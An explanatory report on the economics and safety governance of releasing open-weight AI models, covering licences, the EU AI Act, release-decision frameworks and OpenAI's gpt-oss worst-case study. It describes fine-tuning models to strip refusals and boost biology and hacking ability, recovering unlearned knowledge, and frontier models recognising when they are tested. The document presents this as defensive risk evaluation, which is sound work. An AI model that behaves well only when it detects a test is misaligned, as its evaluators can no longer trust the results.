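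As Chinese open models caught up, the gap between their prices and OpenAI's narrowed. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot still published its weights, but its pricing suggests that it expected customers to pay more for quality.

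A developer can also sell access for a while before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot opened its paid service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. RedMonk finds that such delays are growing. Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American ones often take a hundred or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk believes that safety reviews explained most of the early delays and that commercial motives are now a much more likely cause. This is an analyst's judgement, but it means that a delay alone is not evidence that a developer was testing for danger.

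### Charging only the large customers

Some developers license their weights free to most users but charge the biggest. Moonshot's licences became stricter as its models improved. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered Kimi K2, only required companies to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the Kimi K3 licence, which Willison (2026) quotes, a business that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

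Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. Everyone else can still download, modify and run the model for free, so the licence lets Moonshot keep the attention and the developers while recovering some of the income from access. This may be especially useful to Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers for a time after the launch because it lacked computing capacity. Other hosts can serve those customers and pay Moonshot a share of the revenue.

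Competition between hosts normally lowers the price of an open model, but the licence may limit this. On 27 July, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. The model's very high running costs could explain the similar prices equally well.

Alibaba offers customers different licence terms depending on the size of the model. RedMonk reports that Alibaba published the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

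### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives developers another reason to publish. It requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to document them, among other duties, but exempts free and open-source models from some of these requirements. The conditions for the exemption go beyond publishing the weights, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's guide, describes them as stringent. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a developer loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain a further licence. Moonshot's revenue threshold looks like a similar restriction. A developer may therefore have to choose between the exemption and the income from large customers.

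The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of these models, including open ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2026) says that for now this covers only models at or near the frontier, and that a developer may submit evidence that its model is an exception. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release does not benefit from the exemption.

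The incentive is therefore strongest for small models whose developers would have earned little from selling access. Publishing the weights saves these developers some paperwork. A leading developer that published its best model would give up far more in fees and save no paperwork. The cut-off is only a rough way to deny the paperwork savings to dangerous models, because it measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do.

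### Do the short-term gains cover the cost?

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to estimate how much of the benefit of openness is immediate and how much comes later. They treat the market as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each company that owns a model chooses how open to make it. In the second, outside developers choose which model to build on, weighing its quality, its openness and the cost of using it. The owner gains in the short term from each developer that adopts its model, for example by selling related services. It also gains in the long term, because adopters publish data, training methods and fault reports that the owner can use to improve its next model, which then attracts more adopters. Jamison and Yu weigh these gains against the drawbacks of openness, mainly the risk that rivals will imitate what the owner has disclosed.

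The data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Adoption is the number of developers on Hugging Face who built on each model in each month. Openness is the average of six scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for the weights, the licence, disclosure of training data, disclosure of the design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model. The small Llama 3.2 scores 0.916. DeepSeek's R1 scores 0.416 because it is hard to adapt and its training data are secret.

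More open models attract more developers, but the effect shrinks as quality rises and reverses for the strongest models. In the adoption equation, the effect of openness is 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's score on an intelligence index between 0 and 1. For the median model, with *q* at 0.169, these coefficients imply that a 0.1 rise in openness increases its share of developers by nearly half relative to the share using none of the models. The effect reaches zero at a *q* of about 0.43. For the strongest model in the data, with *q* at 0.575, the same rise in openness reduces the relative share by about a fifth. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most developers to run themselves, so openness is worth less to them. This is a second reason, besides the fees a leader gives up, why the incentive to publish weights weakens near the frontier.

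Adoption also appears to improve the next model. Across 62 pairs of successive models, having a hundred more outside developers was associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the next model. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few pairs, and a company whose models are becoming popular may also be spending more on the next one.

Jamison and Yu then combine these results. If a company chooses openness to maximize its profit, it will keep opening its model until the cost of a little more openness equals the gain:

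marginal cost = short-term gain + long-term gain.

The study finds that short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs at the time. Longer-term gains must therefore explain the rest, and the study describes openness as an investment in future models and market share. Only Qwen shows a short-term gain clearly different from zero. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral are too uncertain to show whether they gained in the short term.

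The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that companies maximize profit. Jamison and Yu do not observe what openness costs or earns a company. They first assume a value for each adopter, 2.5 in arbitrary units, and work out what the costs would have to be for the companies' choices to maximize profit. They then hold those costs fixed and estimate how much of them each kind of gain accounts for. This second step puts the value of an adopter at only 0.03, and feeding that value back into the first step makes the calculation unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the estimated costs enormously, though the long-term gain remains the larger of the two in every version. The two gains are also hard to separate statistically, since both grow with the number of adopters.

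The method does not account for other motives. If a company published its models because its founders believed in open research, Jamison and Yu's equation would still have to balance, so the effect of that belief would appear as a high long-term gain or a low cost. Their result is evidence that immediate income does not explain openness, but it cannot show whether companies publish weights as a long-term investment or out of a commitment to openness.

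The result is also limited as evidence about publishing weights, because all 95 models are available for download and therefore score 1 for weights. The data include no company that considered publishing a model and decided against it. The models differ in licence, documentation and ease of use, so the estimates concern how open a company makes a model that it has already decided to release. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they leave out competition with closed models, and they call their estimates preliminary.

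### One model, three owners

Companies with the same model can make different decisions about publishing its weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three companies each own an identical model and have already paid for its training. Each could earn $400 million a year by keeping it closed and selling access. If they publish the weights, other hosts enter the market and this income falls to $50 million, but each company gains something else.

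| Invented figures, $ million a year | Seller of model access | Chip maker | Advertising platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit if closed** | **400** | **400** | **400** |
| Access income left after publication | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention and new customers | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit on extra chip sales | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lower AI costs and cheaper suppliers | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| **Profit if published** | **110** | **1,050** | **450** |

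The seller of access keeps the model closed. The chip maker readily publishes it, and so does the advertising platform, though it gains only slightly by doing so. Suppose the model improves until it is among the best in the world, and selling access would bring in $900 million while the other figures stay the same. The chip maker still publishes the model, but the platform now keeps it closed. The platform's decision could change in this way without any change in its managers' views on openness or danger.

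Companies don't always take the position their column predicts. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, but also reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights. A company gives up much less by signing a letter than by publishing a flagship model.

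The table leaves out everyone who is neither an owner nor a customer. Suppose that publishing the original model would help fraudsters steal $700 million a year from the public, and that keeping it closed would prevent this. The figures in the table and the three decisions would stay the same. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a laboratory's objective as its profit minus the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears, for instance through lawsuits. In the example, the advertising platform gains $50 million by publishing, so it would keep the model closed if it had to bear more than about 7% of the losses. The chip maker gains $650 million, so its threshold is about 93%.

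Commey points out that the same gap can lead to too much secrecy. The seller of access also leaves out the value of publication to hospitals, researchers and security teams that cannot use its service, so it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. All three owners can fill in the table without testing what the model can do. A test result would affect their decisions only if it changed one of the figures or if they had agreed beforehand to let it override the figures.

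## How would a release decision based on evidence of risk work?

For a test result to override the business case, a developer has to settle several questions before the result arrives. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for this in 2025, and Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Still, the published proposals overlap enough to piece together a procedure. A developer would:

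1. name the threats it is worried about;
2. choose what to compare the release with;
3. test the model without hosted safeguards, and again after modifying it as an attacker might;
4. compare the results with a threshold, leaving a safety margin for error;
5. choose the form of access;
6. record who decided, and why.

### Naming the threats

The risk that a model will help with cyberattacks is too vague to test as stated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asks analysts to begin by describing the misuse, who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. It observes that discussions of cyber risk often group together separate threats, such as finding flaws in other people's software and writing malware.

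The choice of threat can change how urgent the problem looks. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies focused on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, and RAND, an American research organisation, looked mainly at general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own and that an attacker would still need real expertise. But RAND warned that general models were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology, while the National Academies mentioned them only as a possible future concern.

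Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would write this description before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The same model may help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist hardly at all, so a developer that chooses the attacker after seeing the results can choose one whom the model doesn't help.

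Describing a single attacker may not be enough to assess the risk of open weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that publication makes the weights available to all of them at once. Because one group can remove a model's refusals for another, a realistic threat may combine a professional team that modifies the model with a novice who uses it.

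Developers also disagree about which threats belong on the list. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The American developer Thinking Machines, however, had outsiders test for it before releasing its Inkling models in 2026.

### Compared with what?

A model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens may add little risk if a search engine gives the same information. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on *marginal risk*, the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst first establishes how common the harm already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers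 how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that six were incomplete. None of the six could establish by itself that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the studies were not necessarily wrong. They also worked through two cases themselves. In one, fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let people with no skill make them too.

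Kapoor and colleagues' other case was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They acknowledged that this assumed the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. By April 2026 that assumption looked much weaker. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts Anthropic's report that its closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within two years, while weights released partly on the basis of that estimate remain in circulation.

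The answer also depends on the baseline. A developer can compare publishing the weights with the model not existing at all, or with offering the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that an API is safe, since people get round its safeguards too. The API is still the relevant comparison for a developer that will sell access to the model either way. Zhang adds that marginal-risk results can mislead because researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

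### Putting harm and benefit on one scale

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of publishing or count the cost of *not* publishing. A simple expected-value calculation can add both. For each threat, let *p*₁ be the yearly probability of harm if the developer publishes the weights, *p*₀ the probability under the next-best form of access, and *D* the damage. The extra expected harm from that threat is

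(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*.

The developer adds this up over all the threats. If *B*₁ is the yearly benefit of publishing and *B*₀ the benefit of the next-best form of access, publishing is worthwhile when

*B*₁ − *B*₀ > sum of (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to compare both the benefits and the harms with the same alternative, such as offering the model through an API. Comparing only the harms would credit publication with everything the model does for its users, even though an API would provide most of those benefits too. It would also be a mistake to blame publication for harm that API customers would have caused anyway.

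In a hypothetical case, the only threat is a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage, and publishing the weights would be worth $300 million a year more to society than offering the model through an API.

| Rise in the yearly chance of the attack (invented) | Expected cost a year | Extra benefit a year | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $10 million | $300 million | +$290 million |
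| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $300 million | +$200 million |
| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | $300 million | −$700 million |

The developer should publish if the rise is 0.1 points, but not if it is more than 0.3 points. If the developer knows only that the rise is between 0.01 and 1 point, the cost could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion, and either decision could be right.

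Averaging over the range does not settle the decision, because two reasonable assumptions about how likely each value is lead to opposite answers. If every value is equally likely, the average rise is about 0.5 points, the expected cost is $505 million and the developer should not publish. If the probability is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rise between 0.01 and 0.1 points is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1, the average is about 0.21 points, the expected cost is $215 million and the developer should publish.

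A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an attack means one extra attack every thousand years on average, so nobody can learn the true figure by waiting and counting attacks. The calculation also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million, but many people would pay much more than $100 million to avoid that risk. The formula still shows which numbers a decision depends on, but a developer can't base a release policy on it.

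### Absolute and relative thresholds

Developers therefore tend to use capability thresholds. They ask whether the model can do a specific dangerous thing, which they can at least try to test, rather than how likely a disaster is. Someone still has to judge how dangerous that ability is, but they can do it calmly, before anyone has set a launch date.

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model could help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, both of which come from a broader framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab.

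A relative threshold compares the model with those already available. Thinking Machines used one for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, whose weights it published in 2026. The company mainly asked whether the models would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It tested them for dangerous knowledge and skills, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

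Relative thresholds measure something close to marginal risk and are fairly easy to apply. The developer runs the same tests on its own model and its rivals', so it doesn't need to know what a score means in terms of real attacks. Their weakness is that each release moves the baseline for the next.

Suppose that publishing a model is unacceptable if it scores 60 or more on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. The best open-weight model scores 46, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most four points more than the best one already published. The next four releases could score 50, 54, 58 and 62, so the last would be unacceptable even though every release followed the rule. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

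An absolute threshold would have stopped the fourth release, but it can also block a model that adds almost nothing because similar models are already available. Companies also set these thresholds for themselves. Özcan and colleagues give the example of May 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous in relation to weapons of mass destruction, and DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outscored it on general benchmarks. They concede that general benchmarks do not measure the same thing as weapons tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. The two companies had no common threshold against which anyone could check their models.

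Tse and colleagues combine both approaches. Their red lines are absolute, but scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them should go through standard tests. One well below them needs only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance.

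That last category is open to doubt. If closed models advance quickly, an open model that could do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026 may soon count as well below the frontier. It would still be as good at finding software flaws as before. Whether it was still dangerous would depend on how many of those flaws people had fixed by then, which its distance from the frontier doesn't measure.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

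A company that offers a model through an API can reasonably test it as customers will use it, with filters and refusals in place. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer of open weights has to test for the most that a capable outsider could get out of the model. This means removing the safeguards and trying to make the model better at the dangerous task, for instance with specialised training data and tools. OpenAI did all of this for gpt-oss.

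Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to comply with dangerous requests, but not training it to get better at the dangerous tasks. Its test is still stronger than most. It shows what the model can do for a user who removes its refusals, but is weaker evidence of how much more capable a team with its own biological data could make it.

The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it grows with the size of the model, so a reassuring result for a small version does not carry over to a larger one. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

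Few developers report testing of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, looking for four evaluation practices suited to open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, if only in a sentence or two. Apart from OpenAI with gpt-oss, no developer reported tests on tampered versions, and none mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering, though some may have done more than they documented.

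### Leaving a safety margin

A developer's own test shows what one team managed in a few weeks, but attackers will have years, and some will have better data. Suppose again that 60 points is the unacceptable level. The developer strips the refusals from its model, trains it on the dangerous task and gets a score of 48. Repeated runs vary by three points, and the team thinks a well-funded attacker might add another ten, so the model could reach 61. A developer that accepts these estimates needs a margin of 13 points and should not publish any model that scores above 47.

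With an API, the developer might accept a smaller margin, since it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it has underestimated the danger. Tse and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that an ability tolerable in a closed model can cross the threshold in an open one, because more people can modify the model and nobody supervises how they use it. They don't say how large the difference should be.

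They do say that a model crosses the threshold when the danger it poses exceeds society's resilience. The danger comes from the combination of the model's abilities, the people who might misuse them and the settings in which they use the model. Resilience depends, for example, on how quickly organisations repair their software and whether companies that sell DNA check customers' orders.

This is sensible, but it makes the threshold hard to define. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, and a developer in a hurry to launch could use that freedom to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The idea of a receiving society also fits open weights poorly. Attackers can download a model in one country and use it against a hospital in another country with weak cyber defences, so resilience in the developer's home country is not enough.

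### Choosing the form of access

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the risk assessment determines how openly a developer releases a model. Most models could stay fully open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data under security rules. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. If no form of release is safe, the model "must not be released at all".

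Özcan and colleagues leave the hardest part of their proposal, setting the thresholds, to government AI safety institutes, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest no levels themselves. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, also from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise calls for stricter conditions on more advanced systems without specifying them.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, which come closer to rules a company could follow:

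- *Green.* The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has modified to do harm. The developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and follows up reports of problems.
- *Yellow.* The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or offers it through an API while it considers whether to publish.
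- *Red.* The model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

A closed developer can often keep a yellow model in service by checking its customers and filtering their requests. Neither measure is possible once the weights are public, so for an open-weight developer a yellow result mostly means delaying publication. If a model turns out to be red after publication, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures for the wider community to take. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, sells access to models and publishes weights, so it has an interest in rules that allow both. The framework gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

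Thinking Machines describes the stages in more detail. A developer might first give defenders access through an API, then open a monitored service to the public, and later let users fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Hosted fine-tuning makes more misuse possible than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor use and cut off access. The company says a developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. One of Thinking Machines' own products, Tinker, is a hosted fine-tuning service.

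Gated downloads are risky because each approved user receives a complete copy of the weights, and one leak makes them public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. An API or a sandbox gives researchers less freedom but keeps the weights in one place.

### Recording the decision

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits on the risk they will tolerate and check against those limits whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release. It also recommends recording the precautions considered and the reasons for choosing among them. Developers could leave details that would help attackers out of the public version of this record and show them to auditors.

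Such a record makes it harder to rewrite the reasons for a release afterwards. If it is dated, an auditor can see whether the threshold was set before the test results came in. It also shows whether anyone considered an API or gated access, or only when to publish. It should name the person who had the authority to stop the release, because a safety team that can only advise may do excellent tests without influencing the decision.

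### What nobody can yet measure or prevent

Even a developer that followed every step would face gaps in the science. Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems, several of which affect the tests themselves. Researchers have no standard way to test tampered models. Results depend on the training data and settings testers choose, and researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps or computing power, which makes studies hard to compare. Most research covers fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing it. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and nobody knows which ones a tester can safely skip.

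A model may also have abilities that standard tests miss. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little extra training and more time to reason raised a model well above its advertised performance. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang pairs this with Anthropic's admission in the same month that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". It had full access to its own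 model and a large safety staff, so a smaller developer can hardly expect to be more certain.

The problems with prevention are just as serious. Casper and colleagues don't know whether developers can ever make a model meaningfully hard to tamper with. One approach is "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have recovered it by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

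Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Experiments have produced models that have much less knowledge of biological threats, perform nearly as well on other subjects, and are hard to retrain on the missing material. In one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The method seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge. It does less to prevent problems such as abusive output, and it may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

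Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given after training. Researchers gave a relevant textbook or scientific paper to a model with no knowledge of biological threats, and it could then answer questions on the subject effectively. Anyone with the weights can connect the model to a search engine. Nobody has properly tested how much this helps a large model with complex tasks. Human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, though, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still slow an attacker down.

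After release, developers struggle to find out what happens to a model. They can build hidden marks into the weights to identify copies, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and compression can make current marks undetectable. Working out which models on a site like Hugging Face were built from which others would take millions of comparisons. This makes it hard to check an earlier estimate of marginal risk against what people did with the model.

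### Does demanding proof always favour closure?

Supporters of open weights can object that if tests can reveal danger but never prove safety, a rule that keeps models closed until someone proves them safe will keep them closed for ever. No evidence could satisfy such a rule, even if it is called evidence-based.

The objection is right if the demand is for literal proof. Özcan and colleagues ask for something less, "credible evidence" that developers can mitigate the risks, and accept that no process guarantees perfect safety. But they also write that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and they expect that a sound policy may eventually keep some models from most of the world. A cautious official could always ask for more evidence unless someone specifies how much is enough.

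A comparative standard is easier to meet. Thinking Machines had to show only that Inkling was unlikely to make matters materially worse, not that it was safe, and it published the weights. Many smaller models could meet the standard with much less evidence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how to match the burden of a test to the information it provides, so that a regulator would not require a burdensome test where a less burdensome one is equally effective. A model with no plausible route to serious harm may need very little testing.

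The formula also includes the benefits people lose when a developer withholds a model, so a developer that withholds its weights for safety reasons should publish its threshold and results too.

Some bias towards waiting is nevertheless reasonable, because a developer who waits can still publish later, whereas published weights cannot be recalled. In the invented cyberattack case, suppose there is an 80% chance that publishing raises the yearly risk by only 0.01 points and a 20% chance that it raises it by a full point. Publishing now has an expected net value of 0.8 × $290 million − 0.2 × $700 million, or $92 million a year. If a year of testing behind an API would reveal which case is true, the developer could then publish only in the lower-risk case, which is worth an average of 0.8 × $290 million, or $232 million a year. Over ten years, publishing at once is worth $920 million, while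 waiting a year is worth nearly $2.1 billion over the remaining nine.

The case for delay depends on the tests being informative. If the developer would know no more after a year, waiting costs $92 million and gains nothing. A developer therefore has a strong case for delay when it can name the test it is waiting for and the result that would lead it to publish, but a weak one when it merely feels uneasy.

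The objection still largely holds for the most capable models. If even Anthropic cannot rule out a dangerous ability in its own system, developers who apply a threshold with a safety margin will often have to withhold the weights, and further testing may not change that. People who want to disperse power are also keenest to see these models released, so the disagreement is about how much unmeasured risk to accept for that benefit.

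A developer that withholds a model's weights for now can at least keep the decision from becoming permanent by default. It could set a date to review the decision and list the developments that would change it, such as better defences or a new test. Thinking Machines accepts that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve. In July 2026 it had not yet worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should stop it, but it promised a more detailed framework covering both.

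## Did safety tests decide whether OpenAI released gpt-oss?

OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for its language model GPT-2. In February it described the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It published larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied possible misuse. Also in August, two young researchers published a replica of the full model. OpenAI released the full model itself in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

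The feared misuse came later, when criminals and propagandists used much stronger models, including OpenAI's own closed ones, to write phishing messages and political posts. Holding GPT-2 back for nine months probably prevented little harm. The decision was partly based on risk, since OpenAI watched for a specific kind of misuse and could have stopped at each stage. But it never published how much misuse would have made it stop.

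For nearly six years after that, OpenAI published no weights for its language models, though it did release some models for speech and images.

### The return to open weights

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 put pressure on that policy. Soon afterwards, someone on Reddit asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about publishing weights. In a reply that Willison quotes, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the highest priority.

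Two months later OpenAI announced that it would publish a capable language model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, explained the plan by saying that customers, both start-ups and developers, wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

OpenAI then postponed the release twice. Altman attributed the June delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he added in the post, quoted by Gizmodo. Samaa TV noted that Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K2 model the same day. Willison, reviewing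 the strong Chinese models released that month, speculated that OpenAI might also have been waiting until its own model was clearly better.

On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a permissive licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) puts the larger model close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on core reasoning tests. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was stronger and closed.

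### Testing the worst case

OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights with a study of how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying it. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), notes that earlier developers mostly reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, rather than what modified copies could do.

The researchers, all OpenAI employees, imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible at either biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, that a model could speed up AI research itself,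 but the researchers judged gpt-oss to be far from a worrying level and did not try to make it better at this.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The team compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

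Removing the refusals was easy. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. The biology results were mixed:

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above | Worse |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two | One point better |
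| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Worse |

The study used a near-final version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the final version, and o3 also scores higher there on hands-on knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 on these and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

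Training for cyberattacks achieved little. On hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system. The team also set up five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and no model could break into any of them unaided. Most failures were general, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time, and more practice at hacking did not fix them.

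OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It did not make that cut for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once their refusals were removed, so the cut seems to have added little safety. The result may also mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing biology data, but the team did not test this.

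### Compared with other open models

Wallace and colleagues also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The comparison was cautious in that the team fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a web browser but did neither for the Chinese models, so it probably understated what an attacker could get out of them. But gpt-oss clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, even before the malicious training. Scientists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. This makes it one of the better tests, and its result fits least well with "no significant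 advance".

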